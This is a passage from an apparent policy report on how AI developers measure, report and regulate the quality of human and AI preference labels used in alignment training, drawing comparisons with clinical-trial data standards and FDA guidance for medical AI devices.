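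But the low kappa is a useful warning. In the first set, at least one annotator marked 40 responses harmful, but both marked only 10 of them. In the second, both marked 485 of 515. The first set gives much stronger reason to doubt that annotators can recognise harmful responses, and neither the 97% agreement nor the AC1 would show that. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) similarly explains low kappas among its AI annotators by saying that they almost always answered "false" and did not agree on the exceptions.

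Kraus and Kroll compared two filters that a technology company might use to stop controversial questions from reaching its chatbot. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. Of the 1,075 questions that at least one filter flagged, both flagged only 64.

If companies published the four counts along with any coefficient, readers could see how often annotators agreed about the rare label.

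### Easy pairs look like good work

Annotators agree more when one response is clearly better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from OpenAI's summarisation data. All 22 annotators chose the same summary of a post about dating a married man, but they split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a post about a road trip.

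Agreement among OpenAI's own researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest type of comparison to 80% on the easiest. A company with the same rates and equal numbers of these two types would report 72.5% agreement. If 90% of its comparisons were the easy type, it would report 78.5%, even though the same people were working in the same way.

If companies had to disclose agreement rates, they might collect worse data to report better figures. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a spread of agreement levels, or at random. The model trained on the spread was the most accurate on new comparisons. They suspect that a model trained only on easy, high-agreement pairs learns superficial signs of quality.

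The same experiment supports measuring agreement, because the lowest-agreement comparisons produced the least accurate reward model. The experiment covered only summaries, and the random set happened to resemble the spread. Still, the results do not justify a company presenting very low agreement as a strength.

Readers could account for how hard the comparisons were if companies described how they made their pairs. OpenAI's hardest comparisons were between two outputs of the same model, and its easiest were between a model's summary and one written by a person. A company that reported agreement separately for each type would gain nothing by adding easy pairs.

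### Raising agreement without improving the labels

The crudest way to raise the agreement rate is to delete pairs on which annotators disagree, which doesn't require anyone to change an answer. If two annotators judge 1,000 pairs and agree on 73%, they disagree on 270. Deleting half of those leaves 865 pairs, and the annotators agree on 730 of them, or 84%. Deleting all 270 raises agreement to 100%.

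Deleting contested pairs can be sensible if neither response is better, but readers need to know it was done. NVIDIA's team left pairs with high disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release. Zhang and colleagues put them back and got a weighted kappa of 0.39 for annotators' preferences. NVIDIA's figure for HelpSteer3, calculated after filtering, was 0.89. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but a reader who saw only the two numbers would probably credit the annotators for the higher agreement.

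A company can also raise its agreement figure by removing the people who disagree. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar method for AI annotators, which excludes a model if agreement, measured by AC1, is more than 10% higher without it. This rule excludes the model whether it is faulty or is the only one that understood the question.

Narrow instructions can also make agreement figures misleading. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by violence and focused on getting their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty call using instructions this way "perfuming the agreement scores". In their example, guidelines told annotators to treat places as fixed, so a sentence about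 Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counted as evidence that she was there.

Annotators may raise agreement figures to protect their income. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that workers who fear losing pay suppress their own views and guess what the customer wants. If two workers make the same guess, their labels will agree even if their views differ. The review also found that people who see a plausible suggestion from a machine tend to confirm it. Auditors who see the original label before giving their own could do the same, which would make the reported error rate too low.

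Agreement sometimes rises because judgements have improved. A clearer instruction can stop annotators from misreading the task, and a discussion can bring up a fact that one of them missed. OpenAI's researchers reached about 95% agreement after discussing comparisons. That figure may well reflect better judgements, but it isn't comparable with the 73% agreement among people who worked alone.

Most of these methods would be visible if companies had to report what they removed and why, and whether annotators worked independently. Kraus and Kroll do this for their own survey. They recruited 86 people, excluded six who failed a control question, and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 for the other 80. The control question tested whether people were paying attention and understood the task, so failing it was a better reason to exclude someone than disagreeing with the majority. A dishonest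 company could still leave deletions out of its report, and only someone with access to the original records would be likely to notice.

### Biases that annotators share

A bias that all annotators share can raise agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work could create one. Annotators who spend long periods reading about abuse or suicide might come to favour replies that comfort the user at once and put off practical advice.

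Suppose annotators who aren't under strain choose a comforting reply over a practical one half the time, and annotators under strain choose it 65% of the time. If strain affects a fifth of judgements, annotators will choose the comforting reply 53% of the time overall. Two annotators affected independently would then agree 50.2% of the time (0.53² + 0.47²), compared with 50% without strain, and no practical check would detect the difference. If strain affected every judgement, agreement would rise to 54.5%, and the company would appear to have improved its labels.

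Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the bias. It might not add much information either, since the judgments of people who share a vendor, a schedule and upsetting material may become more alike. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as 48 independent people.

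Nobody has shown that this happens in preference data. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. A company with timestamps and annotator identities could check whether people's choices change during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, which would be more informative than another agreement rate.

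Two groups of annotators can also each be consistent while measuring different things. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI annotator's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human groups. The AI's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. Each group's combined ratings were reliable, so a check within either group would not have revealed a problem. A company reporting that its AI annotators "agree with humans" should therefore state which humans.

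An outside audit can reveal a shared bias only if the auditors do not share it. Specialists from a crisis service might notice that annotators had neglected practical advice, but they might also have spent years reading the same kind of material as the annotators and have the same bias.

### When the annotators are copies of one model

A company can ask the same model to label the same pair twice. If it has turned off the randomness in the model's answers, the two labels will nearly always match. The company could truthfully report close to 100% agreement, but the figure would show only that the process is repeatable, because the second label is hardly an independent judgment.

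The same is partly true of different models if they tend to make the same mistakes. For $n$ annotators whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the equivalent number of independent annotators is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With no correlation, ten annotators count as ten. With exact copies, the correlation is 1, and ten annotators or ten thousand count as one.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much correlated errors reduce the evidence that multiple annotators provide for preference labels. They created ten annotators by running five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average error correlation was 0.21, so the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent annotators. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although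 they came from three different companies, together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent annotators.

The two annotators in the study that were closest to being copies of each other were trained from the same model with different random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices in training). Adding the second increased the equivalent number by only 0.11.

Unanimous votes are weaker evidence than they look when annotators make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI annotators provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

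Hossain and colleagues recommend checking AI annotators against a small set of trusted labels. In one test, the set had 100 pairs. The trusted labels can reveal shared errors even if some of them are wrong. When the researchers deliberately reversed up to 10% of them, the average error correlation among the ten annotators rose only from 0.21 to 0.23.

Checking AI annotators against human labels can also show when extra votes are not helping. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, GPT, Claude and Grok were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time. A company should not simply pursue independence either, because a more independent group can be less accurate. On general preferences, a mixed group of 11 models was equivalent to 3.8 independent annotators, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. GPT, Claude and Grok were equivalent to only 1.4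 but were right 93.3% of the time. A useful report would name the models and give their accuracy against human labels and how often they made the same mistakes.

### Reporting rules and their limits

A company that collects several labels per item should report their full distribution. Suppose five annotators judge each of 300 pairs of responses. In one dataset, every pair has a single dissenter. In another, the annotators are unanimous on 100 pairs and split three to two on the other 200. Two annotators picked at random would agree 60% of the time in both datasets. But the disagreement in the first might come from one careless annotator, while the second has many questions that divide people.

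Xu and colleagues go further and ask developers to release each annotator's individual labels, as HelpSteer2's creators now do. They accept that accounting for different views costs more. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 people per sentence before the distribution of answers stabilised. At that rate, the imaginary company would need 4.5 million judgements for all 300,000 comparisons, but only 7,500 for a random sample of 500.

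Companies should also give figures by category, because an average can hide large differences, and they should choose the categories before they see the results. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three AI annotators checked replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven safety criteria. The average kappa with a human consensus was 0.66, but it ranged from 0.34 for one model on one criterion to 1.00 for another model on its best criterion.

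A company that excludes items or annotators should publish agreement before and after filtering, with the number of each it removed for each reason. In the deletion example, reporting "73% before we removed 135 contested pairs, 84% after" would prevent the misunderstanding.

Even with all this, two companies' figures would come from different items. An independent body could fix that with a common test set, giving every company the same 500 pairs to mix in with its annotators' ordinary work. Harmful responses would then be equally common for everyone, and the pairs equally hard. The body would need to keep the pairs secret and replace them regularly, or companies could coach their annotators on the answers. Some pairs would also have no reference label that was fair to every company, because one may tell annotators to prefer short answers and another may not. Good work on the 500 test pairs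 would not prove that the annotators were equally careful with the other 300,000.

None of these rules would expose a bias shared by annotators, auditors and the people who wrote the test set, or settle whose judgement the labels should reflect. Suppose 60% of annotators at two companies want a chatbot to answer a political question and 40% want it to refuse. One company follows the majority because it recruited a representative sample of the public. The other overrules the majority because it hired annotators to apply its own policy. The chatbots would do opposite things even though the companies' label distributions were identical.

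## The case for reporting to regulators, and what clinical data standards show

As a compromise between publication and secrecy, developers could measure label quality by a stated method, keep the records, and show them to a regulator or an independent auditor, with little or nothing released to the public. Inspectors could read each company's annotation instructions, see how it recruited annotators and look up who made the final decisions. They could then find out why two companies with identical label distributions built chatbots that do opposite things, which nobody could learn from a published table of rates. Casper and colleagues allowed for this approach when they proposed that companies could disclose some details of RLHF to auditors instead of the public.

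Confidential reporting to regulators would answer several objections to publication. Inspectors can read annotation instructions and sample items, which companies have good reason to hide from rivals. They can also ask how many contested pairs a company deleted before it calculated its agreement rate, so a flattering figure is less likely to mislead them. But a charity choosing a chatbot for a crisis line would have to trust the inspectors, and might not learn what they had concluded.

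Clinical research is the main precedent for reporting to regulators. Regulators can examine drug companies' data in detail, even though the companies have trade secrets and strong reasons to present their results favourably. However, companies have to report less about errors than people who cite this precedent might expect.

### How clinical researchers count errors

In a traditional trial, a nurse writes a blood pressure reading in the patient's chart, someone copies it onto the trial's form, and someone else types the form into a database. Each step can introduce errors. The standard method for counting them is in *Measuring Data Quality*, a chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's guide to good practice, which the society last revised in 2008 and republished in 2023:

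$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{number of errors found}}{\text{number of fields inspected}}$$

Data managers often give error rates per 10,000 fields to avoid small decimals. A field is a single entry, such as a date of birth. In the chapter's example, inspectors find 10 errors in 100 fields of demographic data and 20 errors in 400 fields of vital signs. The demographic data has half as many errors but twice the error rate, at 1,000 per 10,000 fields compared with 500 for the vital signs.

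A common limit is 50 errors per 10,000 fields overall, or 0.5%. Many organisations allow only 0 to 10 errors per 10,000 fields for critical variables, which are the ones that a trial's main safety and efficacy results depend on, and 20 to 100 for the rest. US federal rules set no minimum level of data quality, so each organisation chooses its own limit and way of measuring it.

The method can change the error rate a lot. In another of the chapter's examples, two vendors inspect the same database and both find 10 errors. Some of its fields, such as the trial's protocol number, fill in automatically, so nobody can mistype them. One vendor counts these fields, divides by 100,000 and reports 1 error per 10,000 fields, while the other leaves them out, divides by 50,000 and reports 2 per 10,000.

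An AI developer could do the same with labels. Suppose each record in the imaginary company's audit has four fields: the annotator's number, the time, the version of the instructions and the chosen response. The auditors found 48 wrong choices in 400 records, so 12% of the choices were wrong, but the company could truthfully report an error rate of 3% by counting all 1,600 fields.

The number of errors can also depend on how people count them. *Measuring Data Quality* raises the question of whether a date with the wrong month and the wrong year contains one error or two. The same question applies to rankings. If an annotator ranks nine responses and badly misplaces one, the auditor could report one misplaced response out of nine (11%) or as many as eight wrong pairwise comparisons out of 36 (22%).

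The chapter recommends that data managers record the number of errors, the error rate, and how they defined the numerator and denominator, so that any reader could recreate the sampling and get exactly the same result. It also recommends that they set acceptable error rates for critical variables and assess the data at least once before locking the database for analysis. For alignment data, the equivalent would be an audit before training begins, when the company can still correct labels cheaply.

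The customary sample sizes are less useful. Many organisations inspect the square root of the study population plus one, and others inspect 10%. For the imaginary company's 10,000 safety comparisons, the square-root rule would mean inspecting only 101 labels, which leaves a wide confidence interval. The chapter also recommends a "statistically appropriate" sample, but a regulator would do better to specify how narrow the interval has to be.

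### What trial sponsors report to regulators

The main international standard for running clinical trials is Good Clinical Practice, which drug regulators agree on through a body called ICH. The current version is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Most of it has applied in the EU since July 2025, and an annex on less conventional trials will apply from January 2027. The guideline puts most of the responsibility for data on the sponsor, usually the company that wants to sell the drug.

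The guideline does not set a maximum error rate. Where relevant, sponsors set their own acceptable ranges in advance for risks that could affect patients' safety or the reliability of the results. If a measurement falls outside its range, the sponsor investigates whether something is wrong with the whole process. The sponsor then describes the breach and its response in the clinical trial report, which regulators receive.

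Suppose the imaginary company had decided before labelling began that agreement below 65% on any topic would trigger an investigation. Agreement on self-harm was 58%, so the company would have had to look for the cause, and might have noticed that none of the annotators had clinical training. The regulator would receive an account of the problem and the remedy, but not necessarily the agreement rates for weapons and fraud, where nothing had gone wrong. A company could avoid investigating and reporting by setting its limit at 50%, but it would have to defend that choice to anyone who inspected its plan.

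Sponsors must also decide in advance which patients or results they will leave out of an analysis, and document the reason for each exclusion. If an AI company likewise had to write its rule for deleting contested comparisons before collecting the labels, it could not choose the rule that produced the best agreement rate.

Regulators can check much of this against the original documents. Sponsors must arrange for inspectors to have direct access to source records, such as patients' charts. Sponsors are also barred from having exclusive control of the data that sites enter, because they could then change it without anyone noticing. Similarly, a labelling vendor could keep its own copy of every annotator's original choice, and an inspector could compare it with the developer's copy.

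Audit reports get more protection. Sponsors' auditors must be independent of the work they audit, but regulators "should not routinely request the audit reports". They can ask for one if they suspect serious violations, or during legal proceedings. The stated purpose, in the European Medicines Agency's text, is to preserve the independence and value of the audit. A sponsor that expected officials to read every finding might hire gentler auditors or ask them to put less in writing.

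This part of the clinical precedent is a reason not to require developers to send every label audit to a regulator. That requirement would give officials more information than drug regulators routinely get, and might lead companies to audit less thoroughly. But the clinical arrangement works only because inspectors can visit and read the source records, so a developer that keeps its audits private can claim to follow clinical practice only if it also allows inspections.

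After a drug trial ends, the sponsor should generally make its results public. The confidential part is mostly the detailed evidence behind them.

### How accurate clinical data are

Published error rates for clinical data vary enormously, although the customary limits suggest that the data are very accurate. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, gathered 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 that reported errors in clinical databases. After they removed nine outlying results, error rates in the remaining 84 papers ranged from 2 to 2,784 per 10,000 fields.

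Much of the variation came from how people processed the data. The table shows the pooled rates as errors per 10,000, alongside other figures for comparison.

| Measure | Errors per 10,000 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Customary limit for critical variables | 0–10 | 0–0.1% |
| Double data entry | 14 | 0.14% |
| Single data entry | 29 | 0.29% |
| Customary overall limit | 50 | 0.5% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 74 | 0.74% |
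| Chinese limit for safety labels | 500 | 5% |
| Abstraction from medical records | 657 | 6.57% |
| The imaginary company's safety labels | 1,200 | 12% |

Abstraction means extracting the facts a study needs from a patient's medical record. Its error rate was about 47 times that of double data entry, in which two people type the same form independently and a third settles any differences. Typing a number from a form takes little judgement, but an abstractor may have to decide whether a doctor's note about "some discomfort after climbing stairs" counts as chest pain. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses usually takes at least as much judgement, so the limit of 50 per 10,000 would be a poor standard for preference data.

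Garza and colleagues warn that error rates for abstraction were high enough to affect decisions. Suppose a trial records whether each patient recovered, and 6.57% of the entries are wrong at random in either direction. The measured difference between the drug and the placebo shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.0657, or 87%, of its true size, and detecting it takes about a third more patients. If the errors favoured one treatment, a larger trial would only measure the wrong difference more precisely.

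The results for double entry are also relevant to annotators who share mistakes. If two typists each made errors on 0.29% of fields independently, both would mistype the same field less than once in 100,000 fields. The pooled error rate for double entry was 0.14%, more than 100 times higher. This comparison is rough because the rates come from different studies and the third person may have settled some differences wrongly. Still, a second typist who cannot read the doctor's handwriting may well make the same guess as the first.

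The pooled rates are averages of very different studies, and the newest papers are from 2008, when many trials still used paper forms. Two studies' rates could also differ by a factor of two or more because they counted differently. Even the published figures were sometimes hard to interpret. When one of the researchers reread a tenth of the papers at least a year later, the two readings were 97% consistent on the number of fields inspected but only 85% consistent on the number of errors. A regulator that let every AI developer count label errors in its own way should expect error rates that are similarly hard to compare.

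### What the FDA asks of medical AI companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a closer precedent for alignment data. It reviews medical devices that use AI, such as software that detects tumours in scans, and people usually have to label the data that developers use to train and test these devices. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what companies should submit for review.

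The FDA calls its version of reference labels a reference standard, which it defines as the "best available representative truth" about each case. The company should explain how it set the standard and how uncertain the standard is. If clinicians set it, the company should also report their number and qualifications, the information they saw, how it combined their answers, and how much their judgements varied. That can include variation between clinicians, between one clinician's repeated judgements of the same case, or both. The company should also assess whether the variation is within commonly accepted standards for the task.

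The FDA asks a company to describe its annotators' expertise, training and instructions, as well as how it checked their consistency and settled disagreements. The agency recommends that annotators work without seeing one another's decisions, and it asks for "a detailed plan for addressing incorrect data annotation". For clinicians, the FDA comes close to asking for an agreement rate. For annotators, it asks only about the company's methods, so a company could describe its consistency checks without giving the results.

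Much less of this would appear on the device's label, which in the FDA's usage includes the manual and other material for users.

| Information | Recommended for the FDA | Recommended for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Source and size of the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Expertise or criteria behind the reference standard | Yes | Yes |
| Uncertainty of the reference standard | Yes | No |
| Variation within and between clinicians | Yes | No |
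| Annotators' training and instructions | Yes | No |
| Plan for wrong annotations | Yes | No |
| The device's measured performance, with confidence intervals | Yes | Yes |

A doctor would therefore learn how well the device performed and what kind of expert had judged the test cases, but not how often those experts disagreed. If a device matches the reference standard in 90% of cases, how to interpret that result depends on whether the experts behind the standard agreed with each other 98% of the time or 75%.

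The FDA also publishes summaries of most devices it authorises. The draft guidance recommends that these summaries describe the size and source of the data and the patients it came from, but lets companies leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Medical AI companies would thus report at three levels of detail, giving the most to the FDA and less to users and the public.

Suppose the imaginary company followed the FDA's list for its self-harm labels. Auditors had counted 27 of 120 labels as wrong, using two specialists and a third to settle disagreements. The company might report that both specialists had rejected 18 of the 27 labels and that the third specialist's vote had decided the other nine. The undisputed error rate would then be 15%, with another 7.5% disputed. If the specialists judged the items again a month later and often reversed themselves, even the 15%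 would be somewhat doubtful. None of this would reveal a trade secret, so the company could just as easily publish it.

The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would not be compulsory, because companies could use another approach that satisfied the law. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its lower-priority list. In spring 2026, the head of the FDA's device centre said staff were still looking at comments (MedTech Dive, 2026). In October, the FDA made the final version a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Two trade associations had objected that the draft partly repeated existing guidance (McCarty, 2025, *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*).

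### Where the clinical analogy fails

A trial monitor who suspects that a blood pressure of 210 is a typing error can check it against the patient's chart. Alignment data has no equivalent record of which response was better. An inspector who suspects that an annotator should have preferred response B to response A can use the log only to confirm that the annotator clicked on A and that the company copied the click correctly.

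Source records would still be worth inspecting. An inspector could use the annotators' original choices to recalculate the agreement rate, count the deleted pairs and check whether annotators worked independently. Written justifications, like those NVIDIA collected for HelpSteer3, would help to distinguish a misreading from a considered opinion. These checks would detect misreported figures, but not a bias shared by all the annotators, such as a preference for long answers.

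Drug regulators can also refuse to let a company sell its product. A sponsor with unreliable data risks losing years of work, so it has a strong reason to find errors before an inspector does. None of the rules in California, Japan or the EU requires a regulator's approval before a company releases a general-purpose chatbot. China's registration process comes closest to such a requirement.

Trial data and training labels also serve different purposes. Trial data are the evidence that a drug works, so errors in them directly weaken the conclusion. Training labels are used to make the product, and a company that trains a chatbot on poor labels can still test whether it behaves badly. The labels used in those tests are the closest equivalent of trial data, so the clinical precedent gives a stronger reason to inspect them than to inspect the training labels. The FDA wants information on both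 training and test data, but it also wants companies to keep test data away from the model's developers and, in general, to collect test data from different hospitals than training data.

Clinicians' readings of medical images resemble preference data more closely than blood pressure readings do. Two radiologists can follow the same instructions, look at the same scan and disagree about whether a shadow is a tumour. There may be no other record to consult, so a company has to rely on a panel and report how much its members' readings varied. A company whose specialists judge replies to suicidal users is in much the same position.

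A biopsy or a later scan may settle whether a patient has a tumour, but no similar test could settle whether a long answer about gold and silver necklaces is better than a short one. The FDA's approach would therefore suit labels about medical facts or dangerous instructions better than labels about taste or political opinion. Preference data also has no commonly accepted standard for how much annotators may vary, so a developer could not answer the FDA's question about whether its variation was acceptable.

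The precedent may be hard to apply to generative AI even within medicine. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, described on its page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper proposes judging such devices partly by their competence, as hospitals and licensing bodies judge doctors. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) explains that the FDA would evaluate the finished device instead of the underlying model alone. The agency also doubts that it could test a representative sample of possible user inputs and device replies.

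If the FDA concentrated on the finished device, training labels would matter less to its decision, but reference labels would still be a problem. The FDA suggests that companies might compare many devices with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians (Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026)), but someone would still have to ask how often the panel disagreed. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) criticises the FDA for not explaining how companies should work out what counts as passing when a device's answers vary. A regulator that asked AI developers to set acceptable ranges for agreement would face the same difficulty.

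### Who would inspect AI developers

One idea in the discussion paper could bring alignment data before a regulator. Many medical chatbots will run on a model that another company built. The device maker may have little access to proprietary information about that model, even though the model can influence when the device refuses a request. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA is considering whether the model's developer could send the agency a confidential file on matters such as the model's architecture and the provenance of its training data. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without seeing it.

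The FDA already uses this kind of arrangement, called a master file. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), one of the firm's lawyers illustrates it with a company that makes gel capsules for other firms' drugs. The capsule maker does not want to share its recipe with customers, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule. An AI developer could put annotator agreement rates and label audits in a similar file.

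Filing would be voluntary, however, so a developer with poor labels could stay out, though device makers might put some pressure on it by choosing models that had a file. The arrangement would cover only models in medical devices, so it could exclude a general chatbot that many people ask about their health, as well as one that only helps with tax returns. The FDA stresses that the paper does not propose any policy or settle whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out these ideas. The agency received more than 500 comments, with competing views on the best approach (RAPS's *GenAI*).

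Inspectors would need skills that few agencies have in one place. To judge the imaginary company's labels, an agency would need a statistician, someone who understood how vendors manage annotators, and specialists in weapons, fraud and self-harm. It would need more specialists for other languages. MedTech Dive reports that staff cuts in 2025 affected the FDA's AI experts, although the agency reinstated some employees. If an agency could not evaluate the files it collected, its oversight would falsely reassure the public.

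Private auditors could do much of the auditing, as they do for trial sponsors. But a developer would choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Clinical research limits this problem by requiring auditors to be independent and letting government inspectors check the same records. AI developers would probably need both safeguards as well. Requiring only an audit would be easier, but nobody would check the auditor's work.

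Government checks could be fairly small. Suppose a company reports that 2% of its labels are wrong. An inspector has specialists relabel 100 at random, having decided beforehand to investigate if at least seven are wrong. If the true rate is 12%, the check will trigger an investigation about 96% of the time. If the company's figure is right, it will do so less than 1% of the time. The check assumes that the company and the specialists apply the same instructions, so the inspector would have to read those first. It is much less useful for finding small understatements, such as a reported rate of 2% when the truth is 3%.

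An agency with few inspectors could start with the topics where bad answers do the most harm and users are least able to recognise them. Similarly, the FDA's paper on medical devices suggests that functions for patients may need tighter controls than functions for clinicians, because patients are less likely to notice errors (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). On that basis, the agency would inspect the imaginary company's 3,000 self-harm comparisons long before its comparisons about restaurant recommendations.

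The agency could publish its findings without releasing the underlying records. It might report that a developer's self-harm labels had failed an inspection, or confirm that the developer had calculated its published agreement rate correctly. The charity could then act on the findings while the company's instructions stayed secret. A bare verdict of "compliant", like those under the Chinese standards, would be less helpful.

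Legislators would need to decide at the start which figures the agency may publish. If a legislature promised AI developers complete secrecy and later wanted to publish their error rates, the developers could cite that promise in court, as Monsanto did with its pesticide data. The legislature could avoid this by promising to protect only instructions, sample items and vendors' prices, and reserving the right to release overall agreement and error rates.

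## How many alignment labels are wrong, and what errors do to a model

Checking labels is worth a regulator's time only if a fair number are wrong and the errors change how a chatbot behaves. In a 2026 audit of a large public preference dataset, an AI model judged about 15% of the labels in a random sample to be clearly wrong, although a panel of three models confirmed far fewer errors than one model alone. Flipping 20% of labels at random usually makes a chatbot somewhat worse, and flipping 40% makes it much worse. Errors that all favor the same kind of response can do more damage at a lower rate, because the model learns them as if they were a real preference.

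### Published agreement figures

Early RLHF papers reported agreement as a plain percentage. NVIDIA uses weighted kappa for its HelpSteer datasets, so the last four rows of the table are on a different scale from the first four.

| Data | Who agreed | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% |
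| OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened annotators with one another | 73% |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Annotators with researchers | About 63% |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, unfiltered | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.49 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, outliers removed | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.84 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences, ties also removed | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.88 |
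| HelpSteer3, filtered | Annotators with one another | Kappa 0.89 |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes training annotators, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their agreement throughout the project. Anthropic's lower agreement figure may partly reflect its decision not to select annotators for agreement. Open-ended conversations are also probably harder to compare than summaries of a few dozen words.

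*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), the source of the HelpSteer2 figures, shows how much filtering can raise measured agreement. The raw kappa was 0.49. Removing outlying judgements and heavily contested pairs, as NVIDIA later did for HelpSteer3, raised it to 0.84, and also dropping pairs whose average judgement was a tie raised it to 0.88. Together, these steps removed about 30% of the pairs.

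Few developers publish enough for outsiders to calculate such figures, and Lambert notes that vendor contracts often restrict data release. OpenAI did release its full InstructGPT annotation instructions in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

### Independent checks of public datasets

Most independent checks of alignment labels use HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Its training portion has about 160,800 pairs of responses, and an annotator chose the better response in each pair.

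Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate computer science course judge 720 of Anthropic's response pairs again, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data. The annotators had an hour's training and deliberately loose instructions. Two of them judged each pair, and each could choose either response or neither. They gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, for a weighted kappa of 0.40. On another 22%, one had a preference and the other had none. On the remaining 19%, they chose opposite responses. The study had no reference labels, so it measures how often annotators disagreed but cannot establish who was wrong.

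The same people also rated every response separately on a five-point scale. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted those ratings into preferences, which matched the person's own direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people matched. Most mismatches involved a tie, and outright reversals made up 12% of the total. Some apparent errors may therefore come from how a developer asks the question.

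In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues at Google (2026) looked for labels that were wrong, not just disputed. To find suspicious labels with little compute, they had a small model estimate how likely the annotator's recorded choice was, first without help and then after seeing a similar pair with its label. They repeated this with each of the 15 most similar pairs. If the examples changed the estimate by an unusual amount, the label might conflict with those of similar pairs, so they flagged the most extreme 5.3% of pairs. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most and decided whether either label was wrong.

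Gemini marked the label as wrong in 32.4% of 8,485 flagged pairs and 14.9% of 1,490 random pairs. In one example from the dataset's test set, a user who had had a few drinks asked about driving. The annotator preferred the response that suggested trying to drive first over the one that recommended taking the bus or an Uber if the user felt drunk.

Song and colleagues told Gemini to mark a label wrong only if it should clearly be reversed, and to ignore cases that could go either way. The 14.9% figure is therefore lower than a count of every label that someone might dispute. But they also showed Gemini each label beside its most contradictory neighbour, which may have made it more likely to mark the label wrong.

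Sampling error is a smaller problem. With 1,490 random pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 17%. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), an audit of image labels with a true error rate of 8.09% needed about 1,400 to 1,500 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. The method used lets auditors stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

The choice of auditor makes a much larger difference. Song and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 re-examine the flagged pairs from the test portion, where Gemini alone had confirmed 191 wrong labels. At least two of the three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were before calling a label wrong. If random training pairs followed the same pattern, the 14.9% would fall to about 9% by majority vote and 3% by unanimous vote. This rough extrapolation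 suggests that an error rate reported without naming the auditor and the threshold could be off by a factor of five. All three auditors are AI models, so they may also share biases.

The same team audited HelpSteer2, where annotators score each response from 0 to 4. It looked for similar responses to similar prompts where one scored 4 and the other below 2. Gemini classified 18 of 70 flagged pairs and 4 of 70 random ones (5.7%) as contradictions between annotators. In one case, two users wanted studies for projects on road-reporting systems. Both responses offered research that appeared to be invented, but one scored 4 and the other 1. The rate for random pairs is not comparable with the 14.9% for HH-RLHF, because it covers only top-scoring responses for which a similar response scored low.

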